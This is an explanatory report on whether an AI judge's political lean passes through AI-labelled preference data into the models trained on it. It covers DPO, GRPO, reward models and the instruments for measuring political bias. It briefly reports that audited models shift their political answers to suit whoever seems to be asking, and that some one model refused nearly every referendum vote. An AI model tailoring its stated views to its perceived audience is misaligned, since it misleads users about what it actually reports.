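# Political and Ideological Lean Passed On Through AI-Labelled Preference Data

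## How AI judges label preference data and how political lean is measured

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in several stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. Later stages teach it how to respond to requests. In one of these, the developer collects two responses to the same request, a labeller marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the labelling and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when another language model does. The labelling model is called the judge, and its choices make up AI-labelled preference data.

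Much of the appeal of AI labels is their low price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that they cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. In a head-to-head test on summarization, human evaluators chose the model trained on AI labels and the model trained on human labels equally often.

Language models often give slanted answers to political questions, and an AI judge is a language model. If it rates one side's answers as better more often than their quality warrants, the model trained on its labels may pick up the slant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI does. It therefore matters how closely the AI's preferences match human judgment and how its bias affects the trained model.

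### One political prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a model in training is asked, "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" The model, which engineers call the policy (a term unrelated to government policy), writes two responses. Response 1 opens with the incomes of low-paid workers and treats job losses as a minor risk. Response 2 opens with the costs to small firms and treats job losses as a serious risk. Both are accurate, clear and equally long.

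In the set-up that Lee and colleagues used, the judge receives a single block of text containing, in order, a preamble that describes the task, sometimes a few worked examples, the request with both responses, and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=". Software then reads the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to one, so the judge doesn't have to write a verdict. Judges, especially small ones, tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the software repeats the query with the responses in reverse order and averages the results. Lee and colleagues also had the judge write out its reasoning before choosing, which brought its labels closer to human ones.

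For the minimum-wage pair, the outcome might be a soft label of 0.6 for Response 1 and 0.4 for Response 2. Many pipelines keep only the winner, which can exaggerate a judge's lean. If a judge slightly prefers one side and gives it 0.6 every time, rounding each label to a win makes the judge appear to prefer that side strongly.

A developer can intervene by changing the preamble. Lee and colleagues tried a short version that essentially asked which response was better, and a long version modelled on the instructions given to human raters. The preamble could also include a neutrality criterion, a written instruction that defines a politically fair response. Without one, the judge has no instructions for choosing between two equally good answers about the minimum wage, so its choice depends on whatever tendencies it acquired in training.

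### From label to trained policy

Labels can reach the policy by several routes. The classic one runs through a reward model, a second network that learns to give any response a numerical score. It rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

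Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance that the first response wins depends only on how much higher its score is than the second's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of about 0.4 gives 60%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%.

Training finds the scores that make the recorded labels most probable under the formula. It does not take into account the judge's reasons for choosing a response. If responses with a left-leaning framing win 60% of comparisons against otherwise equal responses without it, the best fit adds a bonus of about 0.4 to their scores. The reward model can then apply that bonus to responses the judge never saw.

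The policy next trains to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as, the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that difference. In the exact solution to this problem, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If a slanted judge prefers one response to another 60–40, the odds of writing the favoured response rather than the other grow by a factor of 1.5 when $\beta = 1$ and about 58 when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal solution, so these figures are not forecasts, but they illustrate how the effect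 of a given label lean depends on the training settings as well as on the judge.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the exact solution above and rearranged it, so that a response's score appears as a ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. They then put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The rescaling term, which is very hard to compute, drops out because only differences between scores count. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to minimize, that needs nothing but labelled pairs:

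$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left( \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right)$$

The winner of the pair is $y_w$ and the loser is $y_l$. Each fraction divides the policy's probability of writing a response by the reference model's, and the loss falls as the winner's fraction rises relative to the loser's. Each update raises the probability of the winning text and lowers that of the losing text, with larger updates for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. If the workers'-income answer keeps winning, the policy becomes more likely to write such answers. DPO has no separate reward model that a researcher could test for political lean before training the policy on it.

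Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works with scores for a whole batch of responses. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The scores can come from a reward model, as they did there, or straight from a judge. In the direct method that Lee and colleagues tested with a different training algorithm, the judge rates a response from 1 to 10, and software averages the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge gives to each. GRPO has the policy write a group of responses to one prompt (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*) and then standardizes the scores within the group:

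$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A response that scores above its group's average gets a positive number, called its advantage, and becomes more likely, while one that scores below the average becomes less likely. A textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of inflating small differences when scores vary little, as on questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

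Standardizing a judge's scores within a group of answers removes the size of its political preference and keeps only the direction. If a judge gives 7.2 to each of two left-leaning answers and 7.0 to each of two right-leaning ones, the mean is 7.1, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Scores of 9, 9, 5 and 5 would produce the same advantages. In practice the answers also differ in quality, which widens the spread and reduces the political part of the advantages, so a small slant should matter most where the answers are otherwise alike.

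### The judge's opinions, its labels, and the policy

Political lean is a systematic tendency to favour one political side, measured against a stated reference point. It can appear in three places in the pipeline, and arguments about transfer easily go wrong when they confuse one with another. The first is the opinions the judge gives when asked. The second is the judge's labels, where lean is how much more often it prefers one side's response when the two responses match in quality. The third is the policy after training.

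An AI judge's opinions may not predict its labels. For example, one judge might favour a higher minimum wage, stricter gun laws and wider access to abortion when asked directly, but pick the left-leaning answer in 50 of 100 matched pairs of political answers when instructed to reward accuracy and completeness. Its opinions lean left, but its label lean is zero. A second judge might answer every opinion question with "it depends" but pick the left-leaning answer in 65 of the same 100 pairs. Its opinion lean is zero, but its label lean is 30 percentage points to the left (65 minus 35). A developer who screened judges with an opinion survey would reject the first judge and choose the second.

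The numbers in that example are invented, but *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) found that five models were fairly neutral when they answered questions on which people disagree, and took a side much more often when they judged responses to them. As an answerer, a model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. As a judge, it compared or scored two responses that argued opposite stances, with ties allowed. Another copy of the same model had written both responses, each within 100 words, and the researchers alternated their order.

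This is good evidence that neutral answers do not guarantee neutral labels. It is weaker evidence about political slant, because the questions ranged from immigration policy to whether biting one's nails in public is rude, and the measure recorded whether a judge took a side but not whether that side was left or right. Some of the verdicts may also have been fair, since the judges weighed the quality of the reasoning and presentation.

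*PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of political values through role-play, found high agreement between judges with different leans. Its early experiments used three judges from across the spectrum of models, with Grok-4.1 furthest right, GPT-4.1-mini furthest left and Claude-3.7-Sonnet near the middle. Their agreement was 0.84 to 0.91 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect. However, they were placing responses on a left–right scale, not choosing the better response, and judges who agree on which of two responses is left-wing can still disagree on which is better.

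### Transfer as a difference between two runs

Suppose a policy leans slightly left before preference training and further left afterwards. It is tempting to blame the judge, but the before-and-after comparison mixes the judge's influence with everything else in that stage: the choice of prompts, the responses on offer, a general reward for caution or for length. To isolate the judge, an experimenter needs two runs with the same starting model, prompts, written criterion, algorithm and settings, and a different judge in each. Transfer is the difference in political lean between the two resulting policies:

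$$\text{transfer} = \text{lean}(\pi_{\text{judge A}}) - \text{lean}(\pi_{\text{judge B}})$$

Suppose a model scores −0.20 before training, on a scale where negative means left. Training with judge A moves it to −0.35, and training with judge B moves it to −0.30. The shift with judge A is 0.15, but 0.10 of that also occurred with judge B, so only 0.05 is a difference between the judges.

The experimenter can hold the responses fixed and swap only the labels with DPO, but not with GRPO, where the policy keeps writing new responses as it trains. The two GRPO runs therefore come to differ in their data as well as their labels, though the change of judge is still the cause. If judges A and B share the same slant, the measured transfer is zero even when both have passed the slant on in full, and this could explain part of the 0.10 that appeared in both runs. A fair test therefore needs judges whose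 label leans differ, and the experimenter has to measure those leans first.

Off-the-shelf judges may not differ much in political lean. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values implicit in models' choices, found that most current models have similar political preferences. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models with Swiss politicians and found that the models agreed with one another more (92.3%) than members of a single party did (88.6%). Both results concern the models' own leans, not their labels, but they suggest that swapping one commercial judge for another could be a weak experiment.

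### The measuring instruments

The oldest approach uses questions from opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans in 15 surveys. Pew also recorded who the respondents were, so the researchers knew how Democrats, Republicans and dozens of other groups had answered each question. They asked the model the same questions, recorded the probability it gave to each option, and compared these probabilities with each group's answers.

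The comparison takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" scores 0. The average over all questions gives an alignment score between 0 and 1. text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored 0.721 with self-described liberals and 0.683 with conservatives, and the difference between these scores indicates its lean.

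OpinionQA's makers regard it as a tool for finding where models depart from human opinion rather than as a target, and say that matching the public exactly could be a bad goal, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023). *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) applied the OpinionQA method to six newer models, measuring the distance between their answers and those of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning respondents separately. It found that the models' answers shift depending on who seems to be asking.

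Surveys measure opinions, so they suit the judge's own lean and that of the finished policy. Matched statements are a more natural way to measure lean in the labels. To build the TwinViews dataset for *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. A reward model scores every statement, and its lean is the difference between the two sides' average scores, divided by the pooled standard deviation so that reward models with different scales are comparable. The three publicly available reward models they tested all scored the left-leaning side higher. To test a judge, one can show it both statements in a pair and count how often it prefers each side. Both methods depend on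 well-matched pairs, because if the model that wrote them made one side's case more skilfully, a preference for good writing would look like a political preference.

Paired prompts test how a model handles two tasks that differ only in the political side they concern. The tester requests, for example, an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and one in favour of the Republicans', and checks whether the model puts the same effort into both. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. A grader model checks for equal depth and helpfulness, acknowledgement of opposing views, and refusals. The main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. High agreement means the grader is consistent, but both models could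 share a slant.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) varies both the political slant and the emotional tone of its questions. It includes five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model follows a written instruction to penalize five kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as the model's own and leaving out a legitimate view. A similar instruction would act as a neutrality criterion if it were added to a judge's preamble.

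Forced choice is the bluntest of these methods. *Utility Engineering* presented models with two possible states of the world, allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply, then swapped the order and asked again. One set of options was 150 proposals for US government policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. From these choices the researchers fitted a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours each proposal, using a formula closely related to Bradley-Terry. To interpret these numbers politically, they ran the same procedure on a language model playing various US politicians, so the politicians' positions are a model's guesses. They then looked at which politicians each model resembled.

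### Left of what?

Nearly all of this material is American. Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as English and US-centric, Fulay and colleagues say the same of their definition of what is political, and Anthropic concentrated on current US debates. OpenAI began with US English, although it reports early signs that the main kinds of bias are consistent across regions. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, has a wider scope, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which ran it in 14 languages, cautions that the test was designed mainly for Western politics.

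There is no agreed definition of political bias, as both Anthropic and *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) acknowledge. *Only a Little to the Left* splits the left–right scale into an economic and a cultural dimension, since a person or a model can be left on one and right on the other. Whether something counts as "left" also always depends on the reference point, such as the average American, the midpoint of a questionnaire or a particular parliament.

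A model's measured political lean can depend heavily on the test and the point of comparison, as Barmettler's Swiss results show. Barmettler gave 66 models a 75-question election questionnaire that 184 sitting members of the Swiss parliament had also answered. All the models were to the left of the parliamentary average, though their average was closest to two centrist parties. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real referendums, using the official voter booklets. One refused nearly everything, so only the other eight models' votes were compared with the parties' recommendations. Most of the eight agreed most closely with centre and centre-right parties. How far left a model was on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted, although only a strong relationship would have been visible with eight models.

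Transfer is the difference between two policies' scores on one instrument, so it does not depend on where the instrument puts its zero. The same scale would give the same figure whether it was centred on the Swiss parliament or the average American. The choice of questions still matters. Two policies might score far apart on an opinion survey but the same on referendums, which would mean the judge had changed what the policy says about principles without changing how it decides concrete cases.

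## The case that a judge's lean passes into the model it trains

Lee and colleagues, who showed that AI labels can match human ones, warned in their paper's impact statement that training on a model's feedback risks carrying its biases into the labels, and that policies trained on those labels may amplify them. Their main concern was medicine, law and employment, where they wanted trained human experts to remain the standard. They did not test whether biases are passed on or amplified in this way.

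Applied to politics, the warning becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Judges have political leans.
2. The lean shows in their labels, so that of two equally good responses a judge picks one side's more often.
3. Training makes the policy follow the labels.
4. Nothing later in training removes what the labels put in.

If all four conditions hold, the trained model ends up further towards the judge's side than it would have with an even-handed judge. A developer could get a slanted model without intending to, even if they ask the judge only for the more helpful answer.

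The argument is stronger for AI labels than for human ones because their errors are more consistent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that, as a rule of thumb, human preference data is high-noise and low-bias, while AI preference data is low-noise and high-bias. Human labellers disagree with one another, and in a politically mixed group their leans partly cancel out, whereas a single AI judge brings the same lean to every comparison.

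Adding more data reduces the effect of random labelling errors, but it doesn't remove a judge's bias. Suppose a judge picks the left-leaning response in 60% of matched pairs, where a fair judge would pick it in 50%. In a sample of 100 pairs, chance alone typically moves the split by about 5 points, so a 10-point excess barely stands out. In 10,000 pairs, chance typically moves it by about half a point, while the excess is still 10 points. Cheap AI labels let developers build very large datasets, which make the lean a clearer pattern for the model to learn.

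One judge's labels can also reach many models. According to the textbook, UltraFeedback, the first prominent preference dataset with AI labels, started the wave of models trained with DPO. Every developer who downloaded the dataset also got any lean in its labels.

### Do judges lean?

The easiest premise to support is that the models available as judges have political leans. *PoliticsBench* put eight models through role-played political dilemmas and scored their replies from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven averaged between 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper also cites a Stanford survey of more than 10,000 Americans that found a left-leaning slant in nearly all of 24 models.

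*PoliticsBench* used three AI judges to score the models, and checked the judges on three control texts. On average, they gave a clearly left-leaning text +50.1, a clearly right-leaning text −62.3 and a balanced text +15.5. All three judges could tell left from right, but on average they placed the balanced text left of centre. If the same offset applies to every reply, correcting for it puts the seven left-leaning models between 9 and 23, and Grok at about −23. This correction is rough because it rests on a single balanced text, but it leaves the seven models on the left by a smaller margin than their original scores suggest.

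The calibration does not prove that the judges favour the left, although the researchers remark that the judges strongly "penalize" the right-leaning response. A score of −62.3 means that the judges placed that response far to the right, not that they thought it was bad, and it may have been more extreme than its left-leaning counterpart. The +15.5 may be partly due to the scoring sheet, which lists ten traits, half counted as liberal and half as conservative. The traits include openness and nuanced pragmatism. A balanced answer is likely to show both, and if they count as liberal, as seems likely, the answer is scored further left for being balanced.

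The offset could even push labels to the right. These judges rate a balanced text as mildly left-leaning, so if they were told to prefer the response closest to the political centre, they would probably favour one that leans slightly right.

### Does the lean reach the labels?

Reward models provide better evidence on preference, since their scores rank one text above another. All three that Fulay and colleagues tested favoured the left-leaning side of their matched statements. In one pair, given in the MIT News article *Study*, the left-leaning statement is that the government should heavily subsidize health care, and the right-leaning one is that private markets are still the best way to make it affordable.

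The lean varied widely by topic. Fulay and colleagues ran a regression on the scores from all three reward models, and its coefficients imply that right-leaning statements scored about 1.4 points below left-leaning ones on climate change, about 0.6 points below on the minimum wage, and about 0.1 points above on taxation. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.6 corresponds to choosing the left-leaning statement about 65% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from pooled scores and the three reward models use different scales, but it suggests that a 60–40 preference is a plausible assumption.

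This mostly does not show the influence of AI judges, because only UltraRM, the largest of the three reward models, relied heavily on AI labels. Its makers trained it on UltraFeedback mixed with an equal amount of data from three other datasets, two of paid labellers' comparisons and one of Reddit votes. The smallest, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), came from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. The model's page lists four training datasets, three of human comparisons and one synthetic. The second reward model, from a project called RAFT, was trained on Anthropic's human comparisons of helpful and harmless responses.

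Of the three reward models, UltraRM had the most AI labels and leaned furthest left, as we would expect if a judge's lean passes into the model it trains. But the lean also grew with size, and UltraRM is the largest, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), against 3 billion for RAFT's reward model and under 1 billion for OpenAssistant's. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that size and training data changed together, and three models are too few to separate their effects. They also found a left lean in most reward models that they trained only on factual statements, which suggests that biased labels are not the whole explanation.

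The two reward models trained mostly or wholly on human comparisons also leaned left. This casts doubt on the idea that human data is low in bias, at least on politics. A developer who replaced an AI judge with human labellers would not necessarily get a neutral reward model.

Part of the gap in scores may also reflect how the statements are written, if the right-leaning ones are less distinctly partisan. When Fulay and colleagues had a small language model guess each statement's ideology, it gave left-leaning statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but right-leaning statements only 0.65 of being conservative. The least certain cases were often conservative ideas in liberal language, such as a defence of school choice that mentioned parents' "values and preferences".

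A second study of reward models had more complicated results. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models, including UltraRM, on opinion-poll questions. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, treating them as the shares of a population that chose each answer. Elle then compared these percentages with the real answers of 60 demographic groups in OpinionQA, the dataset of Pew survey questions, and ran a similar comparison on PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

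How closely reward models matched respondents' opinions depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. On PRISM, the match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another, where 1 is a perfect match. A reward model that matched the average respondent poorly tended to match every group poorly. A developer's choice of off-the-shelf reward model therefore greatly affects whose opinions earn high scores.

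Yet the reward models mostly matched the same groups best. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 across political parties. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education, while groups with more extreme political views ranked low, so the order did not simply run from left to right. Both studies tested UltraRM, so a reward model can favour left-leaning statements in matched pairs without resembling left-leaning Americans in a poll. Elle collected the data in 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

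When preference training uses a KL penalty, the trained model depends on the size of the reward gap between responses as well as their ranking. A judge that prefers the left response 51% of the time and one that prefers it 90% of the time rank the pair identically, but with $\beta = 0.5$ and an even starting split, the ideal policies would write that response 52% and 99% of the time. Elle's argument that reward models with the same rankings would produce the same trained model does hold for methods that keep only the top-ranked response.

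A set of labels can lean toward "no stance" as well as toward the left or right. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) asked three open models of about 7 billion parameters each to label the stance of 280 posts about abortion as "against", "favor" or "none". Human labellers had marked 67.5% of the posts "against". Given a plain instruction, one model labelled 27.9% "against", and the other two labelled 43.9% each. The models labelled most of the "against" posts they missed as "none".

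Kotte tried three other instructions: one stressed safety and fairness, one described the model as a mechanical labelling function, and one let it reason before answering. The best result from any combination was 53.9%, still almost 14 points too low. The safety instruction worsened the results for two of the three models. Kotte calls this tendency to turn strong positions into bland ones "neutrality bias".

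The name may slightly overstate the result. Four times as many posts opposed abortion as supported it, so a general tendency to choose "none" would mostly affect opposing posts even if it applied equally to both sides. A specific tendency to miss anti-abortion views would produce much the same totals, so the error rate for each side is needed to tell the two apart. The task was also to classify other people's posts, not to choose the better of two chatbot responses.

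Still, it suggests an effect that a left–right score would miss. If a judge had the same habit when comparing responses, the policy would learn to avoid clear positions, perhaps even when a user asks for the best argument on one side. The policy could then have no political lean but give much less useful answers to political requests.

The evidence makes it likely that some judges' own lean affects their labels, but it does not show how large that effect is for a modern judge given a careful prompt. The reward models in these studies scored bare statements and poll answers, whereas most political requests to a chatbot call for longer and more mixed answers.

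### What training does with a 60–40 preference

How much could a modest label lean matter? Take the two equally good answers about the minimum wage, and suppose that the judge prefers the left-leaning one 60% of the time. The best-fitting score gap is again about 0.4, or exactly $\ln 1.5$. Suppose also that the starting model writes each answer half the time, and ignore all other possible answers. The formula for the ideal policy under the KL penalty, which Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, also use, then gives these odds:

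$$\frac{\pi(\text{left})}{\pi(\text{right})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times e^{0.405/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the odds are 2.25 to 1, so the policy gives the left-leaning answer 69% of the time. The table shows how often the ideal policy would give that answer for this judge and two judges with weaker leans. The last column uses $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO.

| Judge picks the left response | Ideal policy, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
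|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

This makes the warning about amplification precise. If a policy starts out evenly split, training it with $\beta = 1$ makes it copy the judge's split. With any smaller $\beta$, it leans further than the judge does, because the objective rewards writing the higher-scoring answer as often as the penalty allows, rather than in proportion to the judge's preference. At $\beta = 0.1$, a judge that prefers one side's answers 52% of the time could in principle produce a policy that writes them 69% of the time.

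Rounding makes the problem worse because it can turn a steady 0.6 into a win every time. No finite gap in scores perfectly fits an unbroken run of wins, so the best-fitting gap keeps growing. The ideal policy's preference for the left-leaning answer grows with it, whatever the value of $\beta$. Xia and colleagues note that when preferences are nearly deterministic, methods based on Bradley-Terry can fit the labels regardless of the KL penalty.

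An alternative called identity preference optimization (IPO) limits the effect by maximizing the chance of winning a comparison directly, without first turning it into a score. That chance cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between two answers cannot grow without limit. In the two-answer example, if the judge always chose the left-leaning answer, the ideal policy would give that answer 62% of the time at $\beta = 1$. For the 60–40 judge at $\beta = 0.1$, the figure is 73%, compared with 98% in the table. The two methods use $\beta$ on different scales, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that the choice of algorithm affects how much of a judge's lean could pass into the model.

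Real training stops well short of these ideal policies, partly because developers run a limited number of updates, and in DPO the updates shrink once the policy ranks a pair as the judge did. Political questions may also be a small part of the data, which leaves the model few examples of left-leaning framing winning. A real model can answer in many ways, and most pairs also differ in accuracy, length or clarity. In those pairs, the judge's political preference decides the label only when the other differences are small.

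Another limit is that developers usually train reward models on responses from the policy's starting point, and the policy's writing becomes less like those responses as it changes. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". A bonus for left-leaning framing, learned from the early responses, might not apply reliably to later ones.

Direct scoring, in which the judge rates each new response during training, avoids staleness. When Lee and colleagues compared it with training through a reward model, using a judge of the same size for both, people preferred the summaries from direct scoring 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that the policy benefited from learning the judge's preferences directly rather than through a reward model. If they are right, direct scoring should also pass on more of the judge's political lean, though they did not study politics.

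In the same paper, Lee and colleagues ran a small test of whether training follows the labels at all. They trained two policies that differed only in how well their AI labels agreed with human preferences, and people preferred the responses of the policy with the better labels significantly more often. Changing only the labels is the right way to measure transfer, but the test measured general quality rather than political lean, and the researchers caution that two policies are too few for a firm conclusion. Experiments that train models on deliberately partisan labels test the political case more directly.

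### When the candidate responses are politically alike

A preference label records which of the available responses the judge chose. If two answers about the minimum wage present the same arguments in the same balanced way, even a judge with strong political preferences will choose on other grounds, such as clarity or length, and the label will carry no political information.

The way a judge's lean could pass into a model is easiest to see in rejection sampling, one of the simplest ways to train on a judge's choices. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes the steps. The current model writes several responses to a prompt, with enough randomness to make them vary. A person or another model ranks them, and the current model then trains on only the best one. Because the model trains only on its own output, the judge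 can only make some of the model's existing tendencies more common.

How much the policy's responses vary politically therefore limits how much of the judge's lean can pass to it. Suppose each response leans either left or right. If the policy writes both kinds equally often, half of all random pairs will contain one of each, and the judge's political preference can affect its choice in all of those pairs. If 95% of the responses lean left, fewer than 10% of pairs are mixed, and if the policy instead always gives the same balanced answer, no pairs are mixed.

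GRPO partly offsets the shortage of mixed groups. Suppose 5% of the answers in a group lean right, all the answers are equally good, and the judge scores the right-leaning ones slightly lower. After GRPO standardizes the scores within the group, each right-leaning answer has an advantage of about −4.4 and each left-leaning one about +0.2. Training therefore pushes the probability of right-leaning answers down strongly, however small the judge's preference. This effect stops once the groups no longer contain any right-leaning answers.

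A judge's lean should therefore matter most when the policy still gives politically varied answers, and least when another stage of training has already made them uniform. Collecting candidate responses from several models, instead of from the policy alone, would probably add variety and so give a lean more opportunity to pass. A lack of political variety limits only the route through political content, so a lean could still pass through other features of the text.

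### Does anything later remove it?

This is the hardest premise to defend in general, because any later stage that trains against political slant would make it false. We can at least show that some obvious remedies are inadequate.

Xia and colleagues point out that mixing a few human comparisons into a large set of AI labels does not generally correct the AI's bias. If 90% of the labels come from a judge that favours the left-leaning answer 60% of the time, and 10% come from even-handed people, the combined labels still favour that answer 59% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy would write it 97% of the time, compared with 98% if all the labels came from the judge.

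Xia and colleagues propose using the human labels to correct for the judge's bias. The judge also labels the pairs that people have already labelled. The method uses the differences between the two sets of labels to estimate how much the judge's bias distorts the training loss, and subtracts that amount. It also adjusts for the possibility that the human-labelled responses came from a different model. In experiments on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, this brought performance close to that of a model trained entirely on human labels.

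A correction of this kind could in principle remove a political lean after the judge has labelled the data. But it moves the policy towards the preferences of the people who supplied the human labels, so if they lean left as a group, the corrected policy will too. The experiments did not measure political lean, so it is also unclear how many human labels on political questions the method would need.

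Another remedy is to tell the reward model whose views to reflect. Elle tried three kinds of prompt, including one that told the reward model to answer as a member of a given group. The effects were small, and the reward models often matched a group better without the prompt, so prompting seems an unpromising way to adjust a finished reward model. The result is weaker evidence about judges that are full language models, because developers train those to follow instructions.

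Developers can also influence a model's answers after training. *PoliticsBench* quotes a standing instruction from xAI that allowed Grok to disregard a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and look for a non-partisan one instead. An instruction like this can change what users see without changing the underlying model. A lean from the judge's labels could then stay hidden when users ask direct political questions but reappear when they make requests the instruction doesn't cover, such as summarizing a debate or drafting a speech.

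## The case that the lean comes mainly from other parts of training

A policy can lean left even if its judge did nothing to cause it. Before a judge compares its answers, the policy has already learned from a vast amount of text in pre-training. It has usually also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. Either stage could have given it a lean.

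The lean may also come from the goals of training. If truthful or harmless answers tend to fall left of centre, rewarding truth or harmlessness would move a model left even with an even-handed judge. If either explanation is right, replacing one judge with another would change the model's politics very little.

### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, then train the result on preference labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined how much of the original language model remains after this training.

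The researchers studied ten leading reward models, each built on one of Meta's Llama models or Google's Gemma models. They gave each reward model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. This covers every possible one-token reply, so the results don't depend on which answers the researchers chose to test. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared the ranks of words that experts had sorted by the values those words express.

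When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based reward models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

These differences concern values rather than party politics. A second word list is closer to politics because it covers five moral concerns that political psychologists link to ideology. In their research, liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives also stress loyalty, authority and sanctity. The Llama-based reward models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Each family therefore ranked a mix of liberal and conservative concerns higher, so the results do not show that either is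 further left.

Christian and colleagues found the same split between achievement and relationships in the word probabilities of the language models themselves, including the versions that had only gone through pre-training. They also rearranged the formula for the ideal policy, much as DPO does, to work out the reward that would turn any model 1 into any model 2:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

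The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect the ranking. The most extreme ratios belong to junk tokens that neither model would write, so the researchers weighted each log ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities. For the prompt "the greatest thing ever", the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model ranked "Freedom" first out of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" second to last, above a formatting symbol.

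To find out how long such differences last, they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. Runs with different amounts of data suggested that mitigating the difference takes about 100,000 pairs. Even that many did not close the gap between either model and a third family, Qwen. These runs started from instruction-tuned versions, so some of the initial gap may come from tuning rather than pre-training.

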